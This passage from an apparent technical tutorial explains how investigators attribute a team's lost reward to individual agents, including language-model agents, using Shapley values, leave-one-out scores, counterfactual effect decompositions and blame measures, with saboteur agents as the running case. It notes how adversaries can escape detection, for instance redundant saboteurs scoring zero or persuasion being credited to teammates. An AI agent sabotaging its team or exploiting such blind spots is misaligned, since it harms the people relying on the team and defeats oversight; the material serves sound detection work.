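A's contribution ranges from 2 to 6 depending on which agents are already in the group, so averaging it loses information. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that if each agent has a fixed score, the scores can add up to the right value for every possible group only if the agents never interact.

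The exact Shapley value also requires testing every possible group of agents, or 2ⁿ conditions for *n* agents, while leave-one-out requires testing only the full team and the team without each agent, or *n* + 1. For ten agents, that is 1,024 conditions against 11, and each may need many episodes.

### Four ways to intervene on a language-model team

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, tested how much these scores depend on what the investigator does to the agent. They used four interventions:

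- Removal takes the agent out and reruns the task.
- Imagined removal asks a language model, the judge, to estimate how well the team would have done without the agent.
- Model replacement keeps the agent's role, instructions and tools but runs it on a different language model.
- Prompt optimisation keeps the model but uses an automatic method to improve the agent's instructions.

Teammates can react to every change except imagined removal, where the judge has to guess what they would do.

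The teams worked on four benchmarks. PlanCraft has crafting tasks from Minecraft, and WorkBench has office tasks involving calendars, emails and customer records. BrowseComp-Plus contains hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. Each team had four or five specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4 in the main tests.

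Lu and colleagues connected the agents in four ways. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system returned the first successful attempt. In decentralised teams, the agents shared their findings with everyone after each round. Centralised teams had an extra agent, the orchestrator, which assigned the work and wrote the final answer. The other agents communicated only with it. Hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, but the other agents could exchange findings with each other.

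None of the agents was malicious. The researchers calculated the scores on 100 tasks per benchmark, then used 200 different tasks to test the effect of acting on those scores. They define a score as the change an intervention causes, so removing a useful agent gives a negative score, whereas the courier scores use the opposite sign.

### The most important agent depends on the intervention

Removing the orchestrator did more harm than removing any other agent in every centralised and hybrid team. It lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, averaged with Shapley weights over groups of every size. Switching the orchestrator to another model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, had much less effect, changing the success rate by −4 to +3 points.

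In the programming teams, only one agent, the Coder, could write or change the solution. Removing it cut success by 62 points in independent teams and 64 in decentralised ones, but improving its instructions raised success by just 2 or 3. A designer who used removal scores to choose which agent to improve would have started with the wrong one. Across all the benchmarks, improving the single agent chosen by removal-based Shapley values gave an average success rate of 44.2%. Choosing the agent by leave-one-out scores that measured the effect of prompt optimisation gave 48.0%, and choosing it by Shapley values for the same effect gave 49.1%.

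For an adversary, model replacement is the closest of the four to a comparison with the reference run, provided the substitute is capable enough to do the agent's job. In a test on PlanCraft with five smaller substitutes, the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. Replacing an adversary with such a weak model would reveal little of the work the adversary failed to do, because the substitute would leave it undone too.

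An agent's measured contribution also depends on which reward is used. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a team of language-model agents that discusses medical cases, and scored it on both diagnosis and medical ethics. Running its specialist doctors on a different model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest gain from any single replacement. Replacing the models of three kinds of agents chosen this way raised the ethics score by 4 points with no loss of accuracy, while removing three lowered it by 4.6 points, so a team can need an agent's role even when the agent performs it badly.

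### Language-model judges predict removals badly

Imagined removal is attractive because it is cheap. On PlanCraft, testing every combination of agents cost about $705 with real removals and $27 with a judge. Lu and colleagues compared the judges' estimates with the real results for every combination.

The table shows the results for two judges on PlanCraft. *R*² measures how accurate the estimates are. It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Rank correlation measures only how well the judge ordered the groups, from −1 for the reverse of the correct order to 1 for the correct order.

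| Team | GPT-5-mini: *R*² | GPT-5-mini: rank correlation | GPT-5.4: *R*² | GPT-5.4: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.38 | 0.47 | −17.90 | 0.18 |
| Decentralised | 0.78 | 0.72 | −10.21 | 0.56 |
| Centralised | −15.61 | 0.74 | −39.48 | 0.67 |
| Hybrid | −2.16 | −0.08 | −7.79 | −0.06 |

The judges were too optimistic. Their predictions were wrong on 30% to 52% of individual PlanCraft tasks, mostly because they predicted success when the reduced team failed. The more capable GPT-5.4 overestimated more than GPT-5-mini did. Where the real results were all close together, *R*² makes the errors look worse than they were, because even a modest error is large compared with the differences between results. In the centralised teams, the judges put the results in roughly the right order, though their estimates of the amounts were badly wrong.

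Lu and colleagues also tried a detailed scoring guide, a round of self-criticism and a majority vote over three judgements, but none of these consistently helped. When they repeated the real removals, the rankings from separate runs correlated at 0.76 to 0.86, so chance explains only part of the judges' errors.

One reason for the errors may be that the judges overestimated how well the other agents on the programming teams would cover for a missing Coder. When the agents worked independently, the judges correctly estimated that a group without the Coder would solve almost nothing, and *R*² was between 0.79 and 0.96. When the agents communicated, the judges gave such groups much higher estimates, although the groups still couldn't write any code. But communication doesn't fully explain the errors, because on the research questions the judges did worst with independent teams.

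An investigator shouldn't treat a language model's estimate of how a team would have done without the adversary as a measurement. The estimate relies on assumptions about how the teammates would have behaved, which is what the investigator wants to find out.

### When leave-one-out is good enough

Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) than testing every combination. The saving was smallest for removals on LiveCodeBench, where it used 165 million tokens instead of 358 million. It was largest for model replacement on WorkBench, where it used 38 million instead of 449 million, though the cost fell only about fivefold, from $282 to $53.

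The scores that need less computation often ranked the agents in an order similar to the Shapley value's. Their average rank correlation with the Shapley value was 0.82 for removal and 0.77 for prompt optimisation, but only about 0.65 for model replacement. Two other methods that test combinations usually agreed with it more closely: the Owen value, which accounts for groups within the team, and the Myerson value, which accounts for who can communicate with whom.

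Part of the agreement on removals comes from agents that are obviously essential. Any method will detect that a programming team fails without its Coder. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

Leave-one-out needs less computation than the Shapley value, and its ranking worked almost as well for choosing which agents to intervene on. The researchers intervened on the agents in the order each method gave and averaged the success rate over the whole sequence. That average was 0.004 lower with leave-one-out, a small difference given a typical average of 0.38. Leave-one-out is therefore a sensible first test for finding an agent that lowers the reward, unless the team contains duplicate agents.

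### Duplicate agents can all score zero

Suppose two couriers each have a key to the depot and the team needs only one key. Removing either courier changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero, although removing both would stop all deliveries. If access to the depot is worth 10 points, the Shapley value gives each of them 5.

Lu and colleagues' WorkBench teams included two agents with the same role and tools for handling customer records and email. Most agents in these teams had leave-one-out scores close to zero. When agents were removed, the rank correlation between these scores and the Shapley value was 0.50 in independent teams and only 0.10 in decentralised ones.

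Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same problem in teams of four agents that answered medical questions. They compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values using Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. Tau was 0.443 in the ordinary test and 0.000, meaning no agreement, in the test with a redundant agent.

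Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, call this effect mutual masking and give a formula for it. Each of their teams is a set of answers by one model to the same question, and the team's value grows when its correct answers use different lines of reasoning. With *m* identical correct answers, the value is log(1 + η*m*), where η is a constant. For η = 1 and eight identical answers, the value is log 9, or about 2.20. Each answer's Shapley value is an eighth of that, about 0.27, while its leave-one-out score is log 9 − log 8, or about 0.12. The duplicates score above zero because each extra copy still adds a little, but their leave-one-out scores add up to less than half of the team's value.

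Partial overlap between agents is enough to lower their leave-one-out scores. Feng and colleagues calculated leave-one-out scores and Shapley values for four specialised language models, using four datasets and four methods of collaboration. Nearly all the leave-one-out scores were below the Shapley values, because the remaining models partly made up for the missing one. The ordinary correlation between the two measures was 0.66, but the rank correlation was only 0.42, so leave-one-out is at best a rough substitute for the Shapley value.

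This may affect their main result too. They compared how well models did alone with how much they added to a group, using five groups of models and three families of collaboration methods. The relationship was not significant in 12 of the 15 combinations and was weak in the other three. They conclude that a model's solo performance is a poor predictor of its value to a group. But they measured that value with leave-one-out, which gives an excellent model a low score if another model in the group can do the same things.

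Redundancy can hide adversaries as well. If two saboteurs each block the same gate, removing either one leaves the gate blocked, so both score zero. An investigator who suspects more than one adversary should also remove agents in pairs.

### A missing agent and a corrupted one

Teammates may find it easier to make up for a missing agent than for one that misleads them. Jiang and colleagues compared the two cases in several teams of language models by removing an agent or making it produce false content. In a medical safety task, four agents handled the facts of the case, the formatting, the risk assessment and the recommended next step. A fifth only passed the answer on, and changing that agent had no effect. The table shows the other four agents' shares of the total damage from each intervention.

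| Agent | Share of damage when removed | Share of damage when strongly corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts | 15% | 33% |
| Formatting | 1% | 1% |
| Risk assessment | 5% | 35% |
| Next step | 78% | 32% |

Removing the risk assessor caused only a small share of the total damage from removals, but corrupting it did as much harm as corrupting any other agent. Jiang and colleagues explain such gaps by saying that other agents can reconstruct missing content or repair the answer later. They have less reason to do so when the risk assessment is false than when it is missing. The two columns show shares of the damage rather than points lost, so they can't be used to tell whether corruption was worse overall. When the task was summarising decisions from meetings, the shares were almost the same for both interventions.

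An agent with a low contribution score in normal operation can therefore still do harm if it turns malicious. In another of Jiang and colleagues' teams, a final agent merged and formatted the others' work. Its contribution score was very low because it added no content of its own. But it was in a position to obstruct all the others' work, and corrupting it made the team's score collapse.

### Deleting an agent or keeping its output

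Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways to evaluate a system without an agent's contribution. Removal deletes the agent and runs the smaller system. Retention keeps the agent but averages over the outputs it might have produced, so it also works in a chain of agents that would break down if one were missing.

In one example, two agents answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. A router then picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 point. If agent 1 is wrong and agent 2 is right, the expected reward is 0.2. Without agent 1, the router would always pick agent 2's correct answer and the reward would be 1, so agent 1's removal score is −0.8. If both are right, agent 1's score is 0, because agent 2 alone would also earn 1.

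Now suppose that agent 1 answers correctly half the time. Under retention, agent 2's right answer stays and agent 1 answers again, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. Agent 1's wrong answer therefore scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If agent 1 is instead an adversary that always answers wrongly, answering again doesn't change the reward, so it scores 0, as it does under the aristocrat utility. To measure an adversary's harm, the investigator should therefore delete it or replace it with a loyal agent.

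Another option is to stop an agent from acting further but leave its recorded output where the others can read it. This is a poor test of influence. If a saboteur has already posted a persuasive false claim, its teammates can react to the claim in both runs, so the harm cancels out of the score. The score then mostly measures the effect of what the saboteur would have done next.

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, avoided this problem in a system where four language models compete for tasks. Each model proposes a plan, all of them grade the plans, and the winner carries out the task. Cheaper models that are losing can revise their plans using stored plans from earlier auctions. To calculate Shapley values, they removed a model from the bidding, the grading and the stored plans, so that its score included its influence on the others.

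In a version without stored plans, the largest model had the highest Shapley value in every group of tasks, although it did not always win the most tasks. Alazraki and colleagues attribute its high Shapley value to its usefulness as a grader. Counting only the tasks it carried out would have missed that part of its contribution.

### What a negative score shows

A negative leave-one-out score means the team earned more without the agent, provided the difference is too large to be chance. This is good evidence that the agent's presence harmed that team on that task, but it doesn't show malice. In Lu and colleagues' tests with other language models, removing the agent that looked most dispensable raised success in 83% of the settings, by 6.4 points on average, and none of those agents was trying to do harm.

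A negative score also doesn't show that teammates reacted badly. In the router example, the wrong answer scored −0.8 although agent 2 never saw it and gave the same answer in both runs. Feng and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which three models proposed the right answer to a chemistry question and a fourth proposed a wrong one. Another model combined the proposals and chose the wrong answer. If the investigator counts that model as a teammate, its choice was a harmful reaction. If the investigator counts it as part of the task setup, no teammate reacted and the whole loss was direct.

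The saboteur's −4 in the courier team is just as ambiguous. Most of it was reaction loss, but a saboteur that destroyed four of its teammates' parcels while they kept to the plan would also score −4. The Shapley value can't separate these cases either, because it uses only the rewards of different groups, not what their members did.

A score of zero or more doesn't rule out a harmful reaction. If the saboteur had delivered four parcels before its teammates got stuck, those deliveries could have offset the harm.

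The investigator still has to run a pinned attack to divide a leave-one-out score into obstruction and reaction. In this case, the teammates repeat what they did when the adversary was absent.

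## Trace one action's effect through a single episode

Suppose a team with an adversary loses a battle, and an investigator wants to know whether one move, such as the adversary's retreat at step 5, caused the loss. The investigator needs to know what would have happened in the same battle, with the same random events, if the adversary had stayed. Contribution scores don't show this because they average over many battles.

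A simulator that logs its random draws can reuse them. But many records contain only what happened, and a hospital can't restart a patient's treatment from the same condition. The investigator then has to infer the random factors from the record.

### Infer the luck, change the action, predict the result

A structural causal model describes each variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything random. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a team's task with two kinds of equation:

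next state = *f*(current state, all agents' actions, noise)

agent's action = *g*(current state, noise)

Every state and every action has its own independent noise term. The functions contain no other randomness, so one complete set of noise values produces exactly one episode. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses the same construction for a single agent to find which of its actions earned its reward.

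The standard method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. Infer the noise, by working out which noise values could have produced the recorded episode and how probable each of them is.
2. Change the action in question and leave every other function alone.
3. Predict the result by running the functions forward with the inferred noise.

For example, the soldier from the discussion of common random numbers chooses its action using a random number between 0 and 1. Low numbers make it attack, middle numbers make it hold, and high numbers make it retreat. The probabilities of these actions are 50%, 30% and 20% beside a loyal partner, and 40%, 30% and 30% beside the adversary. In the recorded battle, the soldier stood beside the adversary and retreated, so its number was between 0.7 and 1. Beside a loyal partner, the same number would have made it hold if it was below 0.8 and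 retreat otherwise, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

A fresh run beside a loyal partner would give a different answer, because the soldier would attack half the time. That correctly predicts the next battle, but in the recorded battle the soldier drew a high number, which never leads to an attack under this rule.

More than one set of noise values usually fits a record, so Triantafyllou and colleagues drew 100 such sets for each record and averaged the results.

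### Three versions of the same episode

The main example is the simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI adviser recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts it or overrides it with another. Suppose the adviser recommended treatment C, the patient died, and the three steps show that recommending E would have saved the patient. E may be the better treatment, or recommending it may have helped only because the clinician would have overridden it.

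An agent-specific effect measures how much of the difference passes through the later actions of chosen agents, here the clinician. Its definition uses three versions of the episode, all with the same inferred noise.

| Version | Action in question | Chosen agents' later actions | Other agents' later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | C | As recorded | As recorded |
| Alternative | E | Their own response to E | Their own response to E |
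| Mixed | C | Copied from the alternative version | Copied from the recorded version |

agent-specific effect = outcome of the mixed version − outcome of the recorded version

The mixed version could not happen naturally, because in it the clinician responds to a recommendation that the adviser never made. Like a pinned attack, it exists only to isolate one part of the effect.

An older measure, the path-specific effect, needs only two versions of the episode. It changes the action and lets the chosen agent respond, but keeps everyone else's later actions as recorded. This goes wrong when the chosen agent responds to what the others do later.

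Suppose an adversary leaves a battle, one marine follows it, and a second marine retreats because the first has gone. We want to know how much of the team's lost reward came from the second marine's retreat. Both marines would have stayed if the adversary had. The path-specific calculation still has the first marine leave, as it did in the recorded battle, so the second marine still retreats and the calculated effect is zero. The agent-specific effect takes the second marine's actions from the version in which everyone stayed and puts them into the recorded battle, which shows how much reward the team lost because of the second marine's retreat.

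Triantafyllou and colleagues give a similar case with a clinician who ignores the adviser's recommendations and takes over only when the patient is in critical condition. A different recommendation changes the patient's condition, which changes whether the clinician takes over. The path-specific effect is always zero here because the calculation also stops the recommendation from affecting the patient's condition. In their tests, removing that restriction produced the opposite error, a nonzero effect through clinicians who never overrode the adviser.

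They applied their own measure to 9,197 alternative actions that would very probably have saved a simulated patient. Even when the clinician largely trusted the adviser, close to 40% of the adviser's actions among these had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician, on a scale where 1 is certain success. An action that looks decisive may therefore have mattered mostly because of what someone else would have done next.

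### Why the more obvious sum fails

An action can affect the outcome through agents' later actions or through the state of the world. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, largely the same researchers divide an action's effect between these two routes. Their formula uses four quantities, and the courier example already gives all four. The recorded episode is the bad defeat, in which the teammates drove back to the depot and the team earned 3 points. In the alternative, the courier works. For simplicity, its sabotage counts as a single action.

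| Quantity | What it compares | Couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | The alternative episode with the recorded one | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Total agent-specific effect | The recorded action, with all later actions taken from the alternative, against the recorded episode | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| State-specific effect | The alternative action, with all later actions as recorded, against the recorded episode | 8 − 3 = 5 |
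| Reverse state-specific effect | The recorded action, with all later actions taken from the alternative, against the alternative episode | 6 − 10 = −4 |

The agent-specific and state-specific effects, 3 and 5, add up to 8, but the total effect is 7. The sum counts one parcel twice. That parcel was late only because of the sabotage and the drive back together, so correcting either one saves it.

The correct formula uses the reverse effect:

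total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

For the couriers this gives 3 − (−4) = 7. The reverse effect starts from the alternative episode, keeps everyone's later actions and puts the recorded action back. It measures how much the team would lose if the better action had influenced the agents but not the world itself.

The proof takes one line. The total effect is the alternative outcome minus the recorded one, and adding and subtracting the outcome of the mixed version splits it into two parts:

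(alternative − recorded) = (mixed − recorded) + (alternative − mixed)

The first bracket is the total agent-specific effect, and the second is the negative of the reverse state-specific effect. This is Pearl's formula for direct and indirect effects, applied to one action in one episode. For the couriers, it gives a reaction loss of 3 and a direct loss of 4, the same values as holding the teammates to the reference run gives. Both losses are positive because they measure what the better action would have gained.

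### A grid where two harmful changes help together

The researchers tested the formula on a small grid. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning, the actors, carried coloured objects from boxes to delivery points, and a language model, the planner, sent them instructions on what to fetch and where to take it. Crossing a coloured cell carried a smaller penalty with an object of the same colour. A pink cell took off 15 points on average with a pink object and 50 with any other, and a green cell took off 10 with a green object and 40 with any other.

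In the recorded episode, both actors delivered pink objects and the team earned 183.2 points. The researchers then made one actor disobey the planner and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, along a route with green cells. The team earned 199.0 points in the published example.

Judging by the penalties, either change alone would have lowered the reward. Carrying the green object along the old route means crossing four pink cells, and carrying the pink object along the new route means crossing four green cells, all at the full penalty. The agent-specific and state-specific effects are therefore both losses, yet the two changes together produced a gain. Adding the two effects could not give the right total, but the formula with the reverse effect did.

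The researchers also divided the agents' part of the effect among the individual agents. The disobedient actor received all of it, and the other actor received none because it had not reacted. The planner had changed its instruction but also received none, because copying only the new instruction into the recorded episode changes nothing while the actor keeps its recorded moves. This is a serious gap when investigating an adversary. If a saboteur misleads a coordinator, which then misdirects the workers, this division would assign the entire reaction to the workers and none to the coordinator.

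In another test, the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead of the actor's choice, this time asking for the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the agents. Similarly, an adversary that can only send messages would cause no direct loss, however much damage it does.

### The patient who might have lived

The sepsis simulator tracks a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and whether the patient has diabetes. Each of the eight treatments is a combination of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or recovers enough to leave earlier. The researchers trained the adviser on a slightly wrong version of the simulator, in which antibiotics work too well and vasopressors too poorly, to give the clinician some reason to override the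 adviser.

In the most closely examined case, the clinician accepted the adviser's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the patient later died. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The recorded outcome counts as 0, so the total effect is 0.82.

Now suppose that the patient still receives ventilation at step 10, but the adviser and the clinician then act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors. The probability of success is 0.374, so 0.374 of the total effect of 0.82 (45.6%) passes through later decisions. Switching from vasopressors back to ventilation while keeping those later decisions lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.374, a reverse effect of −0.446. The remaining 0.446 (54.4%) therefore passes through the patient's state.

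The researchers also divided the part of the effect that passes through the patient's state among the later states. Each state's share depends on how much knowing what would have happened there reduces the uncertainty about the effect. In this case, almost all of the uncertainty came from step 13, three steps after the decision. In a larger test with 437 actions, a few states usually accounted for most of it. An investigator can use the shares to choose which moment to examine closely, but they don't measure where the harm occurred. If nothing in the task is random, there is no uncertainty to reduce, and the method can't divide the effect among states.

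### Individual effects don't add up either

A single case could be unusual, so the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and looked for alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. They found 8,728. For each one, they calculated its effect through the clinician, through the adviser and through both.

The two individual effects did not add up to the joint one, and the gap was as large as 95%. In an invented example, the clinician's changed decisions alone would raise the probability of success by 0.1, the adviser's alone by 0.2, and both together by 0.5. The individual effects add up to 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 arises only when both respond.

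The Shapley value removes the gap by averaging each agent's contribution over both orders. The clinician adds 0.1 when counted first and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 when counted second, so its share is 0.2. The adviser adds 0.2 when counted first and 0.4 when counted second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to the joint effect of 0.5. The shares added up to the joint effect in all 8,728 cases.

The shares also changed sensibly when the researchers varied the clinician's trust in the adviser. As trust rose, the adviser's share rose and the clinician's share of the agents' part fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted everything. But all these cases are failed treatments that one different action would probably have saved, so they are weak evidence about failures that built up gradually, where no single action made such a difference.

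### Apply the method to an adversary

The published tests involve a clinician with an adviser, a planner with two actors, and six agents crossing a graph. None includes a saboteur, so applying the method to one goes beyond those tests.

The investigator should choose only the teammates as the agents whose responses count. The total agent-specific effect includes every agent's later actions, and the adversary is one of those agents. If it had stayed in the battle at step 5, it might also have behaved differently at step 6, and that change is part of the adversary's own conduct. With only the teammates chosen, the adversary's later actions stay as recorded in the mixed version:

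reaction loss = outcome of the mixed version − recorded outcome

direct loss = outcome of the alternative version − outcome of the mixed version

The two parts still add up to the total loss, because the one-line proof works for any mixed version. The direct loss now includes reward lost through whatever the adversary did later because of its first move.

However, changing one action may have almost no measurable effect. An adversary made to stay at step 5 can still walk off at step 6 and do nearly the same damage. The same problem hid the two saboteurs who blocked one gate. It is safer to replace all of the adversary's actions from a chosen step onwards with a competent agent's. *MACIE* draws substitute actions for a whole episode from a baseline policy, averages the result over several draws and identifies the steps at which the new episode differs most from the recorded one. If the replacement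 starts at the first step, the mixed version is a pinned attack for one recorded episode.

The record doesn't show what a competent agent would have done in the malicious agent's place, so the investigator must average over the actions it might have taken. The randomness affecting the teammates may be easier to infer, because many trained agents always choose their network's highest-scoring action, which leaves only the game's randomness.

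The equations also assume that every agent sees the full state. A StarCraft soldier doesn't, and its network may also keep a memory of earlier observations. The investigator can include each agent's observations and memory in the state, but then the log has to contain them.

### The answer depends on how luck carries over

The soldier example relied on a hidden assumption that the soldier goes through its possible actions in the order attack, hold, retreat. Changing the order to attack, retreat, hold leaves each action's probability the same, so the soldier's behaviour would look identical in any number of battles, but the counterfactual answer changes. With the new order, a soldier that retreated beside the adversary must have drawn a number between 0.4 and 0.7. Beside a loyal partner, a number up to 0.5 would have made it attack, so it would have attacked with probability 1/3 and never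 held. With the original order, it would have held with probability 1/3 and never attacked.

Neither more data nor experiments can show which order is right, because nobody can observe the same soldier with the same luck beside both partners. Without an assumption about how luck carries over, the probability that the soldier would have attacked could be anything from 0 to 1.

Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values have a fixed ranking and that, in any given circumstances, a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked value. They proved that if this holds and the investigator knows the rankings, the recorded behaviour of the system determines the agent-specific effect. The assumption restricts only the counterfactual answers, not how the team or the task can behave, because a noise-monotonic model can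 reproduce the probabilities of any such task.

Some variables, such as the size of a penalty, have an obvious ranking, but how to rank antibiotics against ventilation is much less clear. In the graph task, where the researchers knew the true model, using a wrong ranking often led to large errors. But reversing the correct ranking did little harm, as we would expect, because it still matches high draws with high draws and low with low.

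Nobody knows the true ranking for the sepsis simulator. The researchers repeated their tests with five other randomly chosen rankings and reached similar conclusions each time. This supports the overall pattern, such as the clinician's share falling as trust rises. It is weaker support for the figures in a single case, because errors in individual cases can cancel out in an average over thousands of actions. An investigator explaining one defeat should therefore repeat the calculation with several rankings and report the range.

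Another option is to calculate the range directly. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all causal models that fit a task with one agent. In its three-state example, the process started in state 0, from which it could reach any of the three states, and moved to state 1. From state 1, the process normally moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Given the observed move, the probabilities of those two outcomes had the process started in state 1 instead could each be anything from 0 to 1 without further assumptions. The popular Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65.

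Lally and colleagues narrow the range with two assumptions. First, the outcome changes only if some other outcome has become relatively more likely. Second, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't become more likely. States 0 and 2 were possible but didn't happen, so their probabilities can be at most 0.4 and 0.6. Since the two must add up to 1, they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

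These formulas assume that the investigator knows the task's ordinary probabilities, but people often estimate them from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in those estimates. In the paper's example, a changed dose may appear to save a sepsis patient under the best estimate, while the patient still dies under other estimates that fit the data equally well. The method therefore looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to the desired result under every model that remains possible. This is a good standard for claiming that one action caused a defeat, but the method so far covers only a single agent.

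*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* suggests using such ranges in its formula, though this would slow the computation. The range for a team's reaction loss could be too wide to be useful, especially in a long episode, because the uncertainty grows with every step.

### What the calculation costs

Estimating a whole team's reaction loss takes little compute. Each set of inferred noise values requires one run of the alternative version and one of the mixed version, so 100 sets require 200 runs.

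Dividing that loss among the teammates takes far more computation, because the exact Shapley value needs a separate mixed version for every group of them. Nine teammates form 511 groups, so 100 sets of noise values would require 51,200 runs. Sampling only some groups requires fewer runs and can still give shares that add up to the total loss. Finding the most important states takes less computation, which grows only linearly with the episode's length.

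Language models make every run slower. On the grid, the planner took up more than 90% of the time needed to produce one alternative episode, although the two actors made most of the decisions. The sepsis tests by Triantafyllou and colleagues used no language model and took about seven and a half hours on a machine with 48 processor cores.

### From cause to blame

Tracing an action shows what it caused, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, separate the two ideas in a way that also suits teams. If an action was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

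1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

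This measure catches some cases that removal scores miss. If two saboteurs each block the same gate, each has a leave-one-out score of zero but a responsibility of 1/2, because one other change would make either decisive. Responsibilities needn't add up to 1, though, so they aren't shares. For example, the sabotage and the drive back each have a responsibility of 1 for the parcel they made late together.

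Blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows which rifle has the live bullets and each is equally likely to have them, every marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator can also judge blame by what an agent ought to have known. A doctor unaware of a drug's well-known side effects may have a degree of blame of 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs, but a high degree based on the standards of the profession.

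Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, proved that a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argues that a group is to blame only if it also knew that it had such a strategy and what the strategy was. By this standard, the couriers were not to blame for losing the three abandoned parcels if they didn't know that the parcels were still at the depot, even though they could have saved them by using the side gate.

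Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, also take into account what it would have cost to act differently. For a single agent, they use a formula that Halpern had developed with Kleiman-Weiner:

blameworthiness = (fall in the probability of the bad outcome) × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs, or from the beliefs it should have had, and *N* sets how much cost matters. An agent's blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative action gives.

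The formula fails for groups. Suppose 100 people fish in a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten people overfish. Each person expects ten others to overfish, so sees no point in holding back. The fish die, and each person's blameworthiness is close to zero. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blameworthiness of the group, which they calculate from how much it could have achieved by coordinating and at what cost. They then divide that blame among the members using the Shapley value.

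In another example, five members of a committee of seven vote against a bill that everyone wants to see passed. One of the five, who believed that each of the other members would vote yes with a probability of 60%, has a blameworthiness of 0.073. Another, with the same beliefs but a lower cost of switching votes, has 0.120. Even a member who voted yes has 0.022, because they could have pressured the others. By the same reasoning, a loyal teammate that could have stopped a saboteur may deserve some blame for not doing so. But the definition allows each agent only one action, while an episode may contain hundreds.

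The effect decomposition could help here because it separates consequences that are easier to foresee from those that are harder. The researchers apply it to the patient who died after the decision at step 10. A clinician should know how a treatment affects a patient, but may not know how the adviser will respond to it, especially if the two have never worked together. Leaving out the adviser's responses gives the clinician 73.5% of the blame. Of that, 54.4 percentage points come from the effect through the patient's state and 19.1 from the clinician's own later decisions. This illustrates how one might assign blame, but the researchers did not test whether people would find it fair.

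An adversary, by contrast, may be trained to cause its teammates' reactions. Li and colleagues rewarded theirs for steering its teammates towards bad actions, so there is no good reason to subtract those reactions from its blame. The teammates took the actions that lost the reward, but they may not have been able to know better from their own observations alone. In the courier team, a designer might recover 3 of the 7 lost points by retraining the teammates, even if the saboteur deserves the blame for all 7.

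## Separate wrong votes from persuasion in language-model teams

In many language-model teams, each agent answers a question, reads what the others wrote and answers again, and the most common answer wins the vote. An adversary can vote for a wrong answer and may persuade some teammates to do the same. Its own wrong vote is part of the direct loss, and the votes it gains through persuasion are part of the reaction loss. The two are much easier to separate here than in a StarCraft battle, because anyone can recount the votes.

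### A vote among five agents

Suppose five agents independently answer two-option questions, and each is right 80% of the time. Then the fifth agent turns malicious.

| What the fifth agent does | Accuracy of each teammate | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Votes honestly | 80% | 94.2% |
| Abstains, and a coin toss breaks ties | 80% | 89.6% |
| Always votes wrong | 80% | 81.9% |
| Always votes wrong and persuades | 70% | 65.2% |

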